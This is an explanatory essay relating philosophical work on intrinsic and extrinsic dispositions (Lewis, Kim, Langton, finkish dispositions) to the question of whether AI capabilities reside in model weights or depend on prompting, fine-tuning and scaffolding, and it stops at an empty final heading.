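# Intrinsic and extrinsic dispositions, and whether AI capabilities reside in model weights

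## What is being said when a trained model is said to have a capability?

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances. A fragile glass, for example, would tend to shatter if struck. A property is intrinsic if exact duplicates can never differ in it, and extrinsic if they can. Philosophers disagree about whether all dispositions are intrinsic. Some hold that a thing's dispositions depend only on its own make-up, while others hold that its surroundings can contribute.

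A version of the same dispute arises in artificial intelligence. Developers announce that a model can write software or pass a bar exam, and regulators want to know whether it can help somebody design a pathogen. But how a model performs a task depends heavily on how people prompt it, any further training they give it and the software they put around it, so it is unclear what exactly has the capability. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) report in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, a survey of open problems, that the field has no agreed definition of "capabilities".

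### What a language model consists of

A neural network passes data through layers of small computing units, and the strength of each connection between two units is called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors over a huge number of examples. No programmer writes rules for grammar or arithmetic into the network. The weights are set within an architecture, which specifies how many layers there are, what connects to what, and which operation each layer performs. Most leading language models use an architecture called the transformer, which uses a mechanism called attention to give some parts of the input more influence than others.

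A model is the weights together with the architecture. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) also treat it this way. They leave out the hardware because people rarely make claims about what a model can do on a particular set of chips.

A language model computes a function that takes a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and returns a score for every token in that vocabulary, so neither its input nor its output is text. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens. After the function returns its scores, a sampling procedure turns them into probabilities and picks the next token, and the computation runs again with that token added to the list.

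A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The usual formula divides each token's score by the temperature, raises *e* to the result and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. If there are only two possible tokens, with scores of 2 and 0, the higher-scoring one has about an 88% chance at temperature 1 and about 98% at temperature 0.5. The same weights can therefore answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so a single success is weak evidence of a capability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every token at random. With enough luck it could output a perfect proof, but nobody would credit it with the ability to prove theorems.

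The prompt is the text the model receives. The same question can be written as many different prompts, and the choice affects how well the model scores. Evaluators now routinely put a few worked examples before the question, or get the model to reason step by step before it answers, because both techniques raise scores on a wide range of tasks, even though neither changes the weights.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights. Developers first pre-train a base model on a large and varied body of data, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international expert review. They then continue the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples (the report mentions a general-purpose model trained further on radiological images), or they use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and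 penalises bad ones. Safety training uses the same methods for purposes such as getting the model to decline harmful requests. It also produces a new set of weights, but some prompts, known as jailbreaks, still get answers out of a model that would normally refuse.

Developers build systems around models. In the *International AI Safety Report*'s example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, filters and web access. The scaffold is the part of a system that feeds the model its inputs, runs the tools it calls and manages what stays in its context. A model alone only scores tokens, but with a good scaffold it can work through a long task on a computer. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download (an open-weight release). Others keep the weights private and sell access, so outsiders can use the model only through a system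 that someone else runs.

Elicitation is any procedure meant to get a model to perform as well as it can, from rewording a prompt to further training. This breadth causes much of the difficulty in saying whether a model has a capability, because training, unlike prompting, changes the model's weights.

### Fragility, and why "can" resembles it

A disposition has a stimulus, the circumstance that triggers it, and a manifestation, the response that follows. For fragility, McKitrick's *The Metaphysics of Dispositions* (1999) gives striking as the stimulus and shattering as the manifestation. A glass that sits in a cupboard for fifty years and then melts in a fire was fragile all that time, although it never broke. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), nothing about an object's actual behaviour ever seems necessary for it to have the dispositions it has.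 Presumably something about the glass's structure makes it fragile. Philosophers call this the causal basis, the property that combines with a blow to cause the shattering.

The claim "This model can solve quadratic equations" is much like these. It can be true of a file on a disk that nobody is running. It is about what would happen if somebody posed the equations, and one failure does not refute it, just as one lucky bounce does not show that a glass is sturdy. The encyclopedia lists "ability" and "capability" among the words that writers have used for dispositions.

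Capability claims also resemble everyday disposition words in that they do not specify their stimulus. Striking is a stimulus for fragility, but it is unclear whether twisting or shaking is too, or whether splintering counts as the manifestation or only shattering does. Philosophers avoid this problem by using explicit phrases such as "the disposition to break in response to being struck", and treat it as a separate question which of those phrases the word "fragile" stands for. Similarly, "can find security flaws in software" does not specify what prompt the model gets, how many attempts it has, or which tools it can use.

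### What a thing can do and what it usually does

"John walks to school" describes a habit. It is still true if he takes the bus in a storm, but not if he mostly drives. Whether he can ride a bicycle is a separate question, since he may be able to without ever having ridden one to school. The philosopher Michael Fara, in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions*, calls statements like this one about John's walking "habituals" and points out that they can be true by accident. For example, it might always rain when a certain man leaves his house, even though he has no disposition to bring on rain.

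AI researchers draw a similar distinction between capability and propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally describes a capability as what the subject can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but produces poor schedules because it favours one age group or gender.

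Their mathematical model also distinguishes capabilities from propensities. More of a capability never lowers the chance of success, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. They give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option pays the most on average, $15, but someone too willing or too reluctant to take risks would not choose it.

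Capabilities and tendencies are both dispositions, but they differ in which circumstances matter. A tendency, or propensity, concerns what the model does across the situations in which it is ordinarily used. A capability concerns what it does when conditions favour success, and someone has to decide which conditions those are. Test scores alone do not settle whether a model has a capability. As Anwar and colleagues observe, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) records the same failure whether the model is incapable of the task, has misunderstood what the questioner wanted, or has had the behaviour suppressed by safety training.

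### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. A developer has a language model and a set of 100 short programs, each with a security flaw. The task is to find the flaw and show how an intruder would use it. An evaluator tests the original model, first with a plain question and then with several worked examples in the prompt. The developer then makes two new versions from the original weights, one by training on similar problems and the other by safety training that makes the model decline such requests.

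| Weights | Prompt | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Plain question | 20% |
| Original | Question with worked examples | 60% |
| Original, after further training | Plain question | 85% |
| Original, after safety training | Plain question | 5% |

A plain question is also a prompt, and somebody chose its wording, along with the tokenizer and the temperature. So although the 20% seems to come from the model with nothing added, it is hard to see why the least helpful wording should give the best description of the original weights.

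The 60% comes from the same weights. If asking badly does not reduce what a person can do, the 60% looks like the better measure. But the model may have learned part of the task from the examples. Anwar and colleagues describe a model that can add, and that can multiply once the prompt explains and demonstrates how to do it by repeated addition. They think it is unclear whether such a prompt reveals an ability or creates one.

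Read literally, the 85% score belongs to a different set of weights. Evaluators still use this kind of training to find out what the original model had in it, reasoning that a little training may only bring out what was already there. The 5% score belongs to yet another set, and it does not show whether those weights lost anything except the readiness to answer.

The original weights have several compatible dispositions. They are disposed to solve 20 problems when someone asks plainly and 60 when the prompt contains examples, just as a glass can be disposed to crack when tapped and to shatter when thrown. This leaves open which of these dispositions people mean when they say without qualification that the model "can" do the task, and whether a disposition to acquire a skill through training counts as already having it.

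### Two answers

One answer, the intrinsic view, is that a capability is a property of the model's weights and architecture alone. A prompt brings out a capability the model already has, just as a blow breaks a glass that was already fragile. Harding and Sharadin come close to this view when they discuss prompting. Their example is Kevin, who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He does worse in a dim room but keeps the ability, because it is in his head. Similarly, they think that when a new prompt raises a model's score, the method of elicitation has changed but the capability has not. On this view, the invented model could already solve 60 of the problems on the day it solved 20.

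The other answer, the relational view, is that a capability is a relation between the weights and something outside them, such as a prompt, a training procedure or a scaffold. On this view, "the weights can find security flaws" is incomplete, just as "the shop is nearby" is incomplete until one knows what it is near. Anwar and colleagues state this view most strongly. They think that even in its simplest use, a language model should be viewed as a multi-party system made up of the model and an elicitation protocol. They do not fully adopt the relational view, though, because they also warn against crediting a model with a capability it got only from the prompt, which makes sense only if there is a fact about which capabilities the model has by itself.

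Both views accept that the weights matter and that a model with no input produces nothing. They disagree about whether two exact copies of the weights could have different capabilities because of where each one is and what people have built around it.

This distinction matters for several practical questions, including open-weight release. On the intrinsic view, anyone who downloads the weights obtains the capability, however little they know about using it. On the relational view, the weights are only one component of the capability, so the same file may have it at a well-equipped laboratory but not on a beginner's laptop.

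The two views also differ on what a failed test shows. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that results depend so heavily on the test examples and the prompt that it is difficult to prove with confidence that a system cannot do something. If the capability is in the weights, a low score may always reflect poor elicitation, and a claim that the model lacks the capability has to cover every untried prompt. If the capability is relational, an evaluator can truthfully report that this model with this prompt and these tools cannot do the task, but the finding lapses as soon as somebody assembles a better combination.

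*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes capabilities that are latent in a model, which prompting or steering (direct adjustment of the model's internal activity) can bring out, from capabilities that are absent and need training. On that basis, the invented model's 60% would count as a capability it has, and its 85% would not. The distinction is convenient, but it depends on how people elicit the behaviour, and a small amount of training might change the model less than a very long prompt changes its performance. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) treats it as an open question whether fine-tuning brings out latent capabilities or adds new ones, and one that must be answered for both capability evaluation and safety.

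The choice also affects who is responsible for a capability. Suppose a law places duties on whoever develops a model with some dangerous capability. If the capability is in the weights, thorough testing of the weights can in principle determine whom the law covers. If it is relational, the company that adds the scaffold may create the capability, and the original developer may have released a model without it.

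## What makes a property intrinsic?

Talk of duplicates relies on the idea that a thing has its intrinsic properties whatever goes on around it. David Lewis (1983), in *Extrinsic Properties*, gives shape, charge and internal structure as examples. Being in debt, being a brother and being within three miles of Carfax, a crossroads in Oxford, are extrinsic because they depend at least partly on something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Properties* (2002) contrasts mass with weight, since an astronaut's mass is the same on the moon but her weight is not.

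The distinction also separates real changes from merely nominal ones. When Socrates died, his wife Xanthippe became a widow, even if nothing happened to her at that moment. Peter Geach called this a "mere Cambridge" change. Philosophers broadly agree that a thing really changes only when it gains or loses an intrinsic property.

The idea is hard to define without circularity. If an intrinsic property is one that a thing has because of how it is, some extrinsic properties qualify. In *Intrinsicality without Naturalness*, Witmer, Butchard and Trogdon (2005) imagine Olive, who is standing by an aquarium and so is within three yards of an octopus. Being near an octopus is part of how Olive is, so the definition counts it as intrinsic. To exclude it, the definition would have to refer to how she is *intrinsically*, which uses the word being defined. The duplication test is also circular, because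 two things are duplicates if they have the same intrinsic properties.

Lewis saw three ways to respond. Philosophers could give up the whole family of notions, which he thought absurd. They could leave one member undefined and use it to explain the others, which he thought acceptable but disappointing. Or they could define one member without presupposing the distinction.

### Kim's definition and its failure

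Jaegwon Kim tried to define "intrinsic" without circularity. In Lewis's simplified version of Kim's proposal, a property is intrinsic if something could have it while existing alone. A thing is alone, or "lonely" in Lewis's term, if its world contains no contingent object wholly distinct from it. Its own parts do not stop it from being alone, because they are not wholly distinct from it, and neither do numbers, which many philosophers think exist necessarily.

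The definition works well for ordinary examples. A cube could be the only thing in the universe, but nobody could be a brother there. Lewis thought it correctly classified almost any extrinsic property a sensible person would mention.

Kim's definition wrongly counts being alone as intrinsic, because something that is alone can have that property. Being alone is extrinsic, since a cube in an otherwise empty universe could have an exact duplicate on a crowded shelf, and the duplicate would not be alone.

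Lewis also showed why a natural patch does not work. The patch counts accompaniment as extrinsic and adds three plausible rules: the negation of an extrinsic property is extrinsic, any property that implies an extrinsic property is extrinsic, and joining two extrinsic properties with "or" gives an extrinsic property. Being alone is then extrinsic, as it should be. So are "square and alone" and "square and accompanied", because each implies an extrinsic property. But being square is just being one or the other, so it is extrinsic too, and the same argument makes every property extrinsic. Lewis guessed that nobody would find a definition along Kim's lines.

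### Langton and Lewis's definition

He gave up that guess in a 1998 paper with Rae Langton, reprinted as Lewis and Langton (1999), *Defining ‘intrinsic’*. They reasoned that if a property is intrinsic, whether a thing has it does not depend on whether the thing is alone or has company. So a thing that is alone should be able to have the property or lack it, and so should a thing with company. They call a property that allows all four cases "independent of accompaniment".

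| Property | Alone, has it | Alone, lacks it | Accompanied, has it | Accompanied, lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubical | A lone cube | A lone sphere | A cube among other things | A sphere among other things |
| Next to a cube | Impossible | A lone sphere | A sphere beside a cube | One of two spheres with nothing else around |
| Alone | A lone cube | Impossible | Impossible | Anything with company |
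| Cubical and alone, or non-cubical and accompanied | A lone cube | A lone sphere | A sphere among other things | A cube among other things |

Being cubical passes, while being next to a cube and being alone both fail. But the long property in the bottom row also passes, even though it is extrinsic, since the lone cube has it and its duplicate on the crowded shelf does not. It passes because there are two unrelated ways of having it, and each covers two of the four cases.

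Langton and Lewis therefore needed to exclude "disjunctive" properties. An "or" alone doesn't make a property disjunctive, since being cubical is the same as being cubical and red or cubical and not red. So they relied on an idea from Lewis's earlier work, that some properties are more natural than others. Being an electron, for instance, is more natural than being an electron or a teapot, because it groups things that are really alike. A property is disjunctive if it is equivalent to a disjunction whose parts are much more natural than the whole.

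They did not commit to one account of naturalness. Weatherson (2001) reports in *Intrinsic Properties and Combinatorial Principles* that they allowed that naturalness might be a basic notion with no definition, that it might depend on which universals (features that different things literally share) exist, or that the natural properties might be those with a special role in our theories.

The definition then has three steps:

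1. A property is *basic intrinsic* if it is independent of accompaniment and is neither disjunctive nor the negation of a disjunctive property.
2. Two things are *duplicates* if they have exactly the same basic intrinsic properties.
3. A property is *intrinsic* if no two duplicates could ever differ in it.

Being cubical is basic intrinsic, so duplicates always share it. Being next to a cube is not basic intrinsic, and duplicates can differ in it, because a sphere beside a cube could have a duplicate with no cube nearby. Step 1 excludes the long property from the table because it is disjunctive, and step 3 classes it as extrinsic because the two cubes are duplicates that differ in it. "Cubical or spherical" is presumably disjunctive too, but step 3 classes it as intrinsic because duplicates can't differ in it.

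The word "could" in step 3 matters because the test has to cover possible duplicates as well as actual ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the property of being a popular man with a mass of 500 kg. If no such man exists, no two actual things differ in having this property, yet it is extrinsic because popularity depends on other people.

### How much rests on naturalness

Dan Marshall and Josh Parsons based an objection on the property of being such that there is a cube. Everything in a world that contains a cube has this property. It allows all four cases: a lone cube has it, a lone sphere lacks it, a sphere accompanied by a cube has it, and a sphere accompanied only by another sphere lacks it. But it is extrinsic, because a duplicate of a sphere that has it would lack it in a world without cubes. So the 1998 definition wrongly counts the property as intrinsic, unless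 the property is disjunctive.

Langton and Lewis (2001) reply in *Marshall and Parsons on 'Intrinsic'* that the property of being such that a cube exists is disjunctive, because to have it is to be a cube or to be accompanied by one. They hold that joining unrelated properties with "or" always makes the result less natural. They also offer what they think is a worse disjunction, "a cube, or a non-cube accompanied by a cube".

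This is hard to assess without knowing what naturalness is. On one of the clearer accounts, which Marshall discusses in *Analyses of Intrinsicality in terms of Naturalness*, a property is more natural the shorter its definition in a language that has words only for the simplest properties and relations. "There is a cube distinct from this thing" is longer than "There is a cube" because it adds distinctness. So being accompanied by a cube is less natural than being such that there is a cube. The reply treats the first property as a more natural part of the second, so it fails on this account.

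Stephen Yablo's complaint was more general. Whether a property is intrinsic is often obvious, and he thought it odd to make this depend on controversial and apparently irrelevant judgements about naturalness. His example, as Weatherson reports it, is the property of being the only round thing. This property is extrinsic but allows all four cases, so Langton and Lewis have to show that its negation is disjunctive. They express the negation as "not round, or round and accompanied by a round thing". But one can equally say "accompanied by a round thing if round", which differs from "round and accompanied by a round thing" only in having "if" instead of "and". It is hard to see why either property should be much more natural than the other.

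Lewis accepted some of this in *Redefining ‘Intrinsic’* (2001). He still found several of the alleged counterexamples unconvincing, but he revised the definition to depend less on contentious comparisons of naturalness.

Marshall argues that "intrinsic" cannot be defined using only logic, possibility and the relation of part to whole. Being a positron is intrinsic, while being "an electron if alone, a positron if accompanied" is extrinsic. But if there are as many possible worlds with a lone electron as with a lone positron, the two properties have exactly the same pattern of possible cases, and a definition in purely logical terms cannot distinguish them. A definition therefore needs a further notion, such as naturalness, unless it makes special assumptions about what properties are.

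### Two ways to repair the definition

Witmer and colleagues define intrinsic properties using the phrase "in virtue of" instead of naturalness, of which they think they have no clear grasp. They also give a good argument against one version of naturalness. Suppose the natural properties are those central to physics. Physicists might discover that the best laws of nature use the property of being either a lone solid or an accompanied liquid. That property would then be intrinsic on the 1998 definition, which seems absurd, since whether it depends on a thing's surroundings is not something for physicists to discover.

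Their own definition keeps the four cases and adds a condition. A thing has a property *in an intrinsic fashion* if the property is independent of accompaniment and so is every property in virtue of which the thing has it. A property is intrinsic if anything that could have it would have it in that fashion. The lone cube has the long property from the table in virtue of being cubical and alone. Nothing accompanied could be cubical and alone, so being cubical and alone is not independent of accompaniment, and the long property is extrinsic.

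They handle Marshall and Parsons's example similarly. A sphere in a world with a cube has the property of being such that there is a cube, and it has this property in virtue of being accompanied by a cube distinct from itself. They don't think the sphere has the property simply in virtue of there being a cube, because the cube and the sphere seem to have the property in different ways, and something has to account for the difference.

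One objection is that "in virtue of" is no clearer than "natural". Lewis himself remarked that a clear enough understanding of "solely in virtue of" would make any further definition of "intrinsic" unnecessary. Witmer and colleagues reply that everybody uses the phrase, or equivalents such as "what makes you so smart?", and mostly agrees about when it applies, while nobody outside a small part of philosophy talks about natural properties. That seems right, but it makes the definition only as reliable as those judgements. The definition also awkwardly implies that being identical with oneself is not intrinsic, because nothing could lack that property and so it fails the four-case test. Witmer and colleagues set such properties aside, on the grounds that the distinction was never meant to sort them.

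Weatherson stays closer to Langton and Lewis. He assumes that a thing's intrinsic properties place no restriction on the intrinsic properties of other things, and asks what the set of intrinsic properties must then be like. If a property is in the set, so is its negation. If two properties are in the set and each is possible, there must be a possible world where one thing has the first and any number of others have the second. Suppose the property of being such that there is a cube were intrinsic. Then its negation would be too, and there would be a possible world where one thing is such that there is a cube and another is such that there isn't. That is impossible, so the property is extrinsic. This argument doesn't require judging how natural the property is. Being the only round thing is also extrinsic, because two things in a world can't both be the only round thing.

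A further principle, about where things are, implies that being a rock is extrinsic, as Theodore Sider had pointed out. A chunk of sandstone in a field is a rock, but an exactly similar chunk in the middle of a boulder is only part of one. If being a rock were intrinsic, the principle would allow one rock to exactly fill a hollow inside another, but the two would then make up a single larger rock.

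Weatherson's method still needs naturalness for one kind of case. Some invented properties apply to cubes, except in a world that consists of a single thing without parts, where they apply to spheres instead. His principles cannot rule these out as intrinsic, so he relies on the judgement that being cubical is much more natural, which few people would contest. Marshall's counterexample is harder to deal with. It is the property of having a part one metre away from something. A marble with another marble a metre away has this property, and a duplicate marble on its own does not, so the property is extrinsic. But a large enough object could have it alone, because two of its own parts could be a metre apart, and the property appears to satisfy all of Weatherson's principles.

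### Is the duplication test circular?

The 1998 definition explains "duplicate" before using it, so it avoids the circularity of the simple test. It is free of circularity altogether only if naturalness can be explained without intrinsicness. Marshall argues that a different definition, which Lewis gave in 1983, is circular because it explains duplicates as things with the same perfectly natural properties, and Lewis needed the notion of intrinsicness to exclude extrinsic properties from the perfectly natural ones. In *Recombination And Intrinsicality*, Ross Cameron argues that definitions like Langton and Lewis's are circular in another way. He argues that they rest on a principle about which combinations of things are possible, and that only a definition of the same kind can justify this principle.

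A circular definition cannot teach the notion to someone who lacks it, but people can use the test without a theory of duplicates. Suppose two coins from the same press are alike down to the last atom, but one is in a country that has withdrawn it from circulation. That coin is not legal tender, though it has the same mass as the other. Anyone can see that being legal tender is extrinsic, and none of the disputes about naturalness would change the answer. Witmer and colleagues make a similar point about knowledge, which people can usually recognise even though philosophers have no agreed definition of it.

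The test is less useful when people disagree about what duplicates have to share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even shape may not be intrinsic, because an object's shape may depend on the curvature of the space it is in. Someone who thinks it does will say that duplicates can differ in shape, and someone who disagrees will say that two things of different shapes are not duplicates, so the test can't settle their disagreement.

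Philosophers can easily get stuck when they disagree about whether a glass's fragility, or a capability of copied weights, is intrinsic. They can avoid this by first agreeing on what makes two things duplicates, without mentioning the disputed property, and then asking whether duplicates could differ in that property. For example, they could define duplicate glasses by the arrangement of their molecules and duplicate weights by the numbers in the file.

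## Why did David Lewis hold that dispositions are intrinsic?

In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis (1997) held that exact duplicates subject to the same laws of nature have the same dispositions, so whether a glass is fragile does not depend on what is near it. He stated this principle while repairing an older theory of dispositions, and most of his case for it depends on how that theory fails.

### The simple conditional analysis

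On the older theory, a thing x is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x would give r if it underwent s at t. For example, a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed this theory.

The theory solved a problem that had troubled Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to define words like "soluble" by what people can observe. His rule was that a thing in water is soluble if and only if it dissolves, which doesn't settle whether a sugar cube that is never put in water is soluble. The theory covers that cube because a statement about what *would* happen in water can be true even if the cube stays dry.

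In 1994, C. B. Martin published a counterexample that had circulated among philosophers for decades. Suppose that a wire is live if and only if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined connecting a dead wire to a machine, the electro-fink, which detects exactly when a conductor touches the wire and reacts, in his words as quoted in *Minkish dispositions*, "by making the wire live for the duration of the contact". The conditional "if a conductor touched the wire, the wire would conduct" is therefore true even before contact, when the wire is dead and lacks the disposition.

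The machine can also run in reverse, making a live wire go dead as soon as a conductor touches it. In this case the wire has the disposition, but the conditional is false. Lewis calls a disposition that would vanish when tested "finkish". He says the earlier dead wire has a finkish lack of the disposition, because testing it would give it the disposition.

Handfield gives a more everyday example in *The metaphysics of dispositions and causes*. A man tends to become violent when drunk, so his companion slips a sedative into his beer, and the sedative works faster than the alcohol. The man has the disposition when he picks up the glass but has lost it by the time he is drunk.

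### Two ways to resist, and the sorcerer

Lewis considered two ways to defend the simple analysis against Martin's examples. One concerns timing. If the wire goes dead at the instant of contact, the story requires instantaneous causation, and people may reasonably distrust their judgements about anything so strange. But if the wire takes a moment to go dead, it is live and in contact with a conductor during that moment, so it should conduct, and the conditional is true after all.

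Lewis replied that many responses take time. Cracks have to spread and charge has to build up, so a disposition can vanish before the process finishes. He therefore replaced Martin's machine with a fast circuit-breaker, like those in ordinary household wiring, and changed the response from any flow of current to a flow strong and long enough to electrocute somebody. If someone touches the wire, current starts to flow, but the breaker trips before it kills them.

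He did not rely on another possible reply, in which the wire detects the conductor before it arrives. A defender could answer that when we imagine the contact, we should hold earlier events fixed, so the wire would not detect the conductor in advance.

The other way to resist is to say that a finkish thing has a compound disposition. If something in a glass's own structure would toughen it on impact, a defender could say that the glass is not fragile, because as a whole it is disposed to toughen and survive. Lewis disagreed, but he avoided the argument by using an example in which the protection comes from outside the glass.

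In his example, a sorcerer takes a liking to a fragile glass that is an exact duplicate of the others from the same production line. He does nothing to it. He only watches, resolved that if anything strikes it he will instantly cast a spell that makes it no longer fragile and stops the breaking. The glass would therefore not break if struck. The argument then goes like this:

1. The sorcerer's glass and an unprotected glass from the same line are duplicates, and the same laws of nature apply to both.
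2. Duplicates under the same laws are disposed alike.
3. The unprotected glass is disposed to break if struck, so the sorcerer's glass is too.
4. The unprotected glass is not disposed to lose its fragility if struck, so neither is the sorcerer's glass.

Step 3 refutes the simple analysis, because the sorcerer's glass has the disposition but would not break if struck. Step 4 blocks the defender's reply that the glass has a compound disposition, because the only protective disposition in the story is the sorcerer's.

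Both steps depend on step 2, the principle that dispositions are intrinsic, and Lewis did not derive that principle from anything more basic. He said that the simple analysis and the principle are both plausible, that we must choose between them because of the sorcerer's glass, and that to him the simple analysis clearly "has the weaker pull". This is a report of an intuition, and it gives someone with the opposite intuition no reason to change their mind.

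Some philosophers have the opposite intuition. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple analysis, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, commits them to saying that the apparently dead wire attached to an electro-fink is really live, since it would conduct if touched. An exact duplicate with no machine attached is certainly dead, so whether a wire is live would depend partly on what is next to it. This is a serious problem only for people who already think that being live is intrinsic. Choi (2009) argues in *The Conditional Analysis of Dispositions and the Intrinsic Dispositions Thesis* that even the thesis that dispositions are intrinsic, properly understood, causes no trouble for the simple analysis.

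*On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* gives an objection to Choi and Gundersen that does not rely on Lewis's principle. To keep words like "fragile" in line with ordinary use, Choi has to define fragility as a disposition to break when struck in the absence of finks and other interference, and Gundersen has to appeal to standard conditions. Neither fully lists what to exclude, and it is hard to see how anyone could without saying, in effect, "whatever would stop a fragile thing from breaking", which uses the notion being defined. If that is right, even people who reject Lewis's principle have reason to doubt the simple analysis.

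### Causal bases, and Willie's brother

Lewis's replacement for the simple analysis starts from causal bases. The causal basis of a glass's fragility, for example, is whatever feature of its structure combines with a blow to make it break. Different fragile things can have different bases. Some break easily because their atoms are irregularly arranged, others because the bonds between their molecules are weak.

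Lewis took the claim that every disposition has a causal basis from Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson. They argue that in a deterministic world, it is already settled whether an object will break when struck. If it will not break, it is not fragile. If it will, some prior condition must be sufficient to cause the breaking, so a fragile object must have a causal basis. Lewis noticed that this argument presupposes the simple analysis, but he thought it still worked after that analysis was corrected, because fragile things mostly do break when struck and those breakings need causes.

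The argument does not show that the whole cause must lie inside the object. Lewis relied on the principle about duplicates for that claim, and he supported the principle with a second example for readers who doubt examples involving sorcerers.

Lewis gives the example of Willie, a weakling and a pacifist who is dangerous to mess with because he has a very big brother who is neither. Having such a protector is an extrinsic property of Willie's, and it would cause anyone who bothered him to come to harm. Lewis reasoned that if extrinsic properties could be causal bases of dispositions, we would have to say that Willie's own disposition makes him dangerous. He thought we want to say instead that the disposition belongs to the brother, because its causal basis is an intrinsic property of the brother.

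The duplication test partly explains why this verdict is appealing. If the brother emigrated, Willie could become an easy target without changing intrinsically, while the brother would still hurt anybody he caught hurting Willie. But the verdict again relies on what we want to say. Lewis began the story by calling Willie dangerous to mess with, and a reader could take that as a plain description of Willie, as McKitrick does in defending extrinsic dispositions.

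Lewis admitted that requiring dispositions to have intrinsic bases could lead to surprises. Physicists might discover that negative charge, the basis of the repulsion between electrons, involves the state of some surrounding medium. Electrons would then not be disposed to repel one another. Lewis thought this risk was worth taking to avoid saying the wrong thing about Willie, which suggests he put a lot of weight on the example.

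### The reformed conditional analysis

Lewis's new analysis keeps a conditional but includes the causal basis in it. A thing x is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if x has some intrinsic property B at t such that, for some later time t′, if x underwent s at t and kept B until t′, then s and x's having B would together be an x-complete cause of x's giving r.

This leaves open what a disposition is. David Armstrong identified a disposition with its causal basis, so one glass's fragility might be a different property from another's. Prior and her colleagues identified it with the property of having some suitable basis or other, which all fragile things share. Lewis leaned towards Prior's view but worded his analysis so that either side could accept it.

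Lewis builds the principle about duplicates into his analysis by requiring B to be an intrinsic property. Having a protective brother cannot be B, because it is not intrinsic to Willie.

The clause about keeping B until t′ deals with finks. The sorcerer's glass would not break if struck, but it would break if struck while keeping its present structure. Both statements can be true because the second concerns a more far-fetched situation, one the sorcerer would prevent. People can still reason well about such situations. The time t′ has to be late enough for the glass to finish breaking.

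Lewis first tried a version that said only that x would give r if it kept B through the stimulus. This version fails for finkish lacks, where an object lacks a disposition but would gain it if the stimulus occurred. Suppose a sturdy glass would become fragile the moment something struck it, and let B be its colour. If the glass were struck and kept its colour, it would break, so the version wrongly counts it as fragile. Requiring B to help cause the breaking rules out colour. It also rules out trick properties such as being either unstruck or broken. A struck glass that kept this property would have to break as a matter of logic, but the property would not cause the breaking.

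Lewis credited Martin with pointing out one more problem. Suppose that breaking requires two intrinsic features, B and B′, and a glass has only B. If the glass were struck, it would gain B′ and break. B would then be one of the causes of the breaking, though the glass does not seem fragile in its present state. Lewis therefore required the blow and B to form an x-complete cause, where x is the glass. Such a cause includes everything that x's intrinsic properties contribute, though it may leave out events elsewhere. The blow and B are not an x-complete cause because B′ is missing, so the glass does not count as fragile.

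Lewis held fixed only the causal basis of a glass's fragility when he considered what would happen if it were struck, although holding fixed its whole intrinsic character may seem simpler. A glass whose whole intrinsic character stayed the same would not bend, vibrate or carry a shock wave, so it would never break. Lewis granted that the glass is disposed to astonish an observer who knew enough physics, by surviving the blow in this way. But he objected that holding fixed the whole intrinsic character picks out only this disposition and misses more noteworthy ones, such as the disposition to break.

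The reformed analysis handles finks well, and it even allows the same glass to have two opposite dispositions, provided that one of them is finkish. But *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* reports a widely shared view that conditional analyses are false, partly because of masks, which block a response while leaving its causal basis in place. Someone can reject the reformed analysis for this reason and still think that duplicates have the same dispositions.

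### Does an intrinsic basis guarantee an intrinsic disposition?

Lewis discussed a case, which he owed more or less to Daniel Nolan, that causes trouble for his principle that dispositions are intrinsic. Styrofoam dishes make a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates styrofoam tears a dish apart when he hears it. Lewis wrote that when this man is within earshot, the dishes are disposed to end up broken if struck. His reformed analysis gives the same result, because the microstructure that produces the sound is an intrinsic property of the dish and would join with the blow to cause the breaking. The cause counts as x-complete even with the man left out, since he is not part of the dish.

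But an exact duplicate in an empty building would survive the blow, so it lacks this disposition. The two duplicates then have different dispositions under the same laws, which the principle rules out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar tension between Lewis's use of the principle against the simple analysis and how he deals with interference elsewhere in the paper.

Lewis's main concern was whether the dishes count as *fragile*. He suggested that the word "fragile" may require breaking by a direct and standard process, which would exclude breaking by a vengeful listener. He did not think every disposition word has this requirement, since HIV is a lethal virus even though it kills indirectly, by weakening the defences against other infections. The requirement explains why "fragile" sounds wrong for a styrofoam dish, but it doesn't address the plainer disposition to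 end up broken if struck, which one dish has and its duplicate does not.

The same difficulty can arise for Willie. Suppose his brother comes running because he recognises Willie's peculiar yelp. The shape of Willie's vocal cords is intrinsic to him, and together with the provocation it would help cause the bully to come to grief. It therefore seems to qualify as B, and the reformed analysis would then assign to Willie the disposition that Lewis assigned to the brother. To keep his verdict, Lewis would need a further condition that limits how much the surroundings may contribute between the stimulus and the response, but still lets HIV count as lethal.

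### Disposition partners

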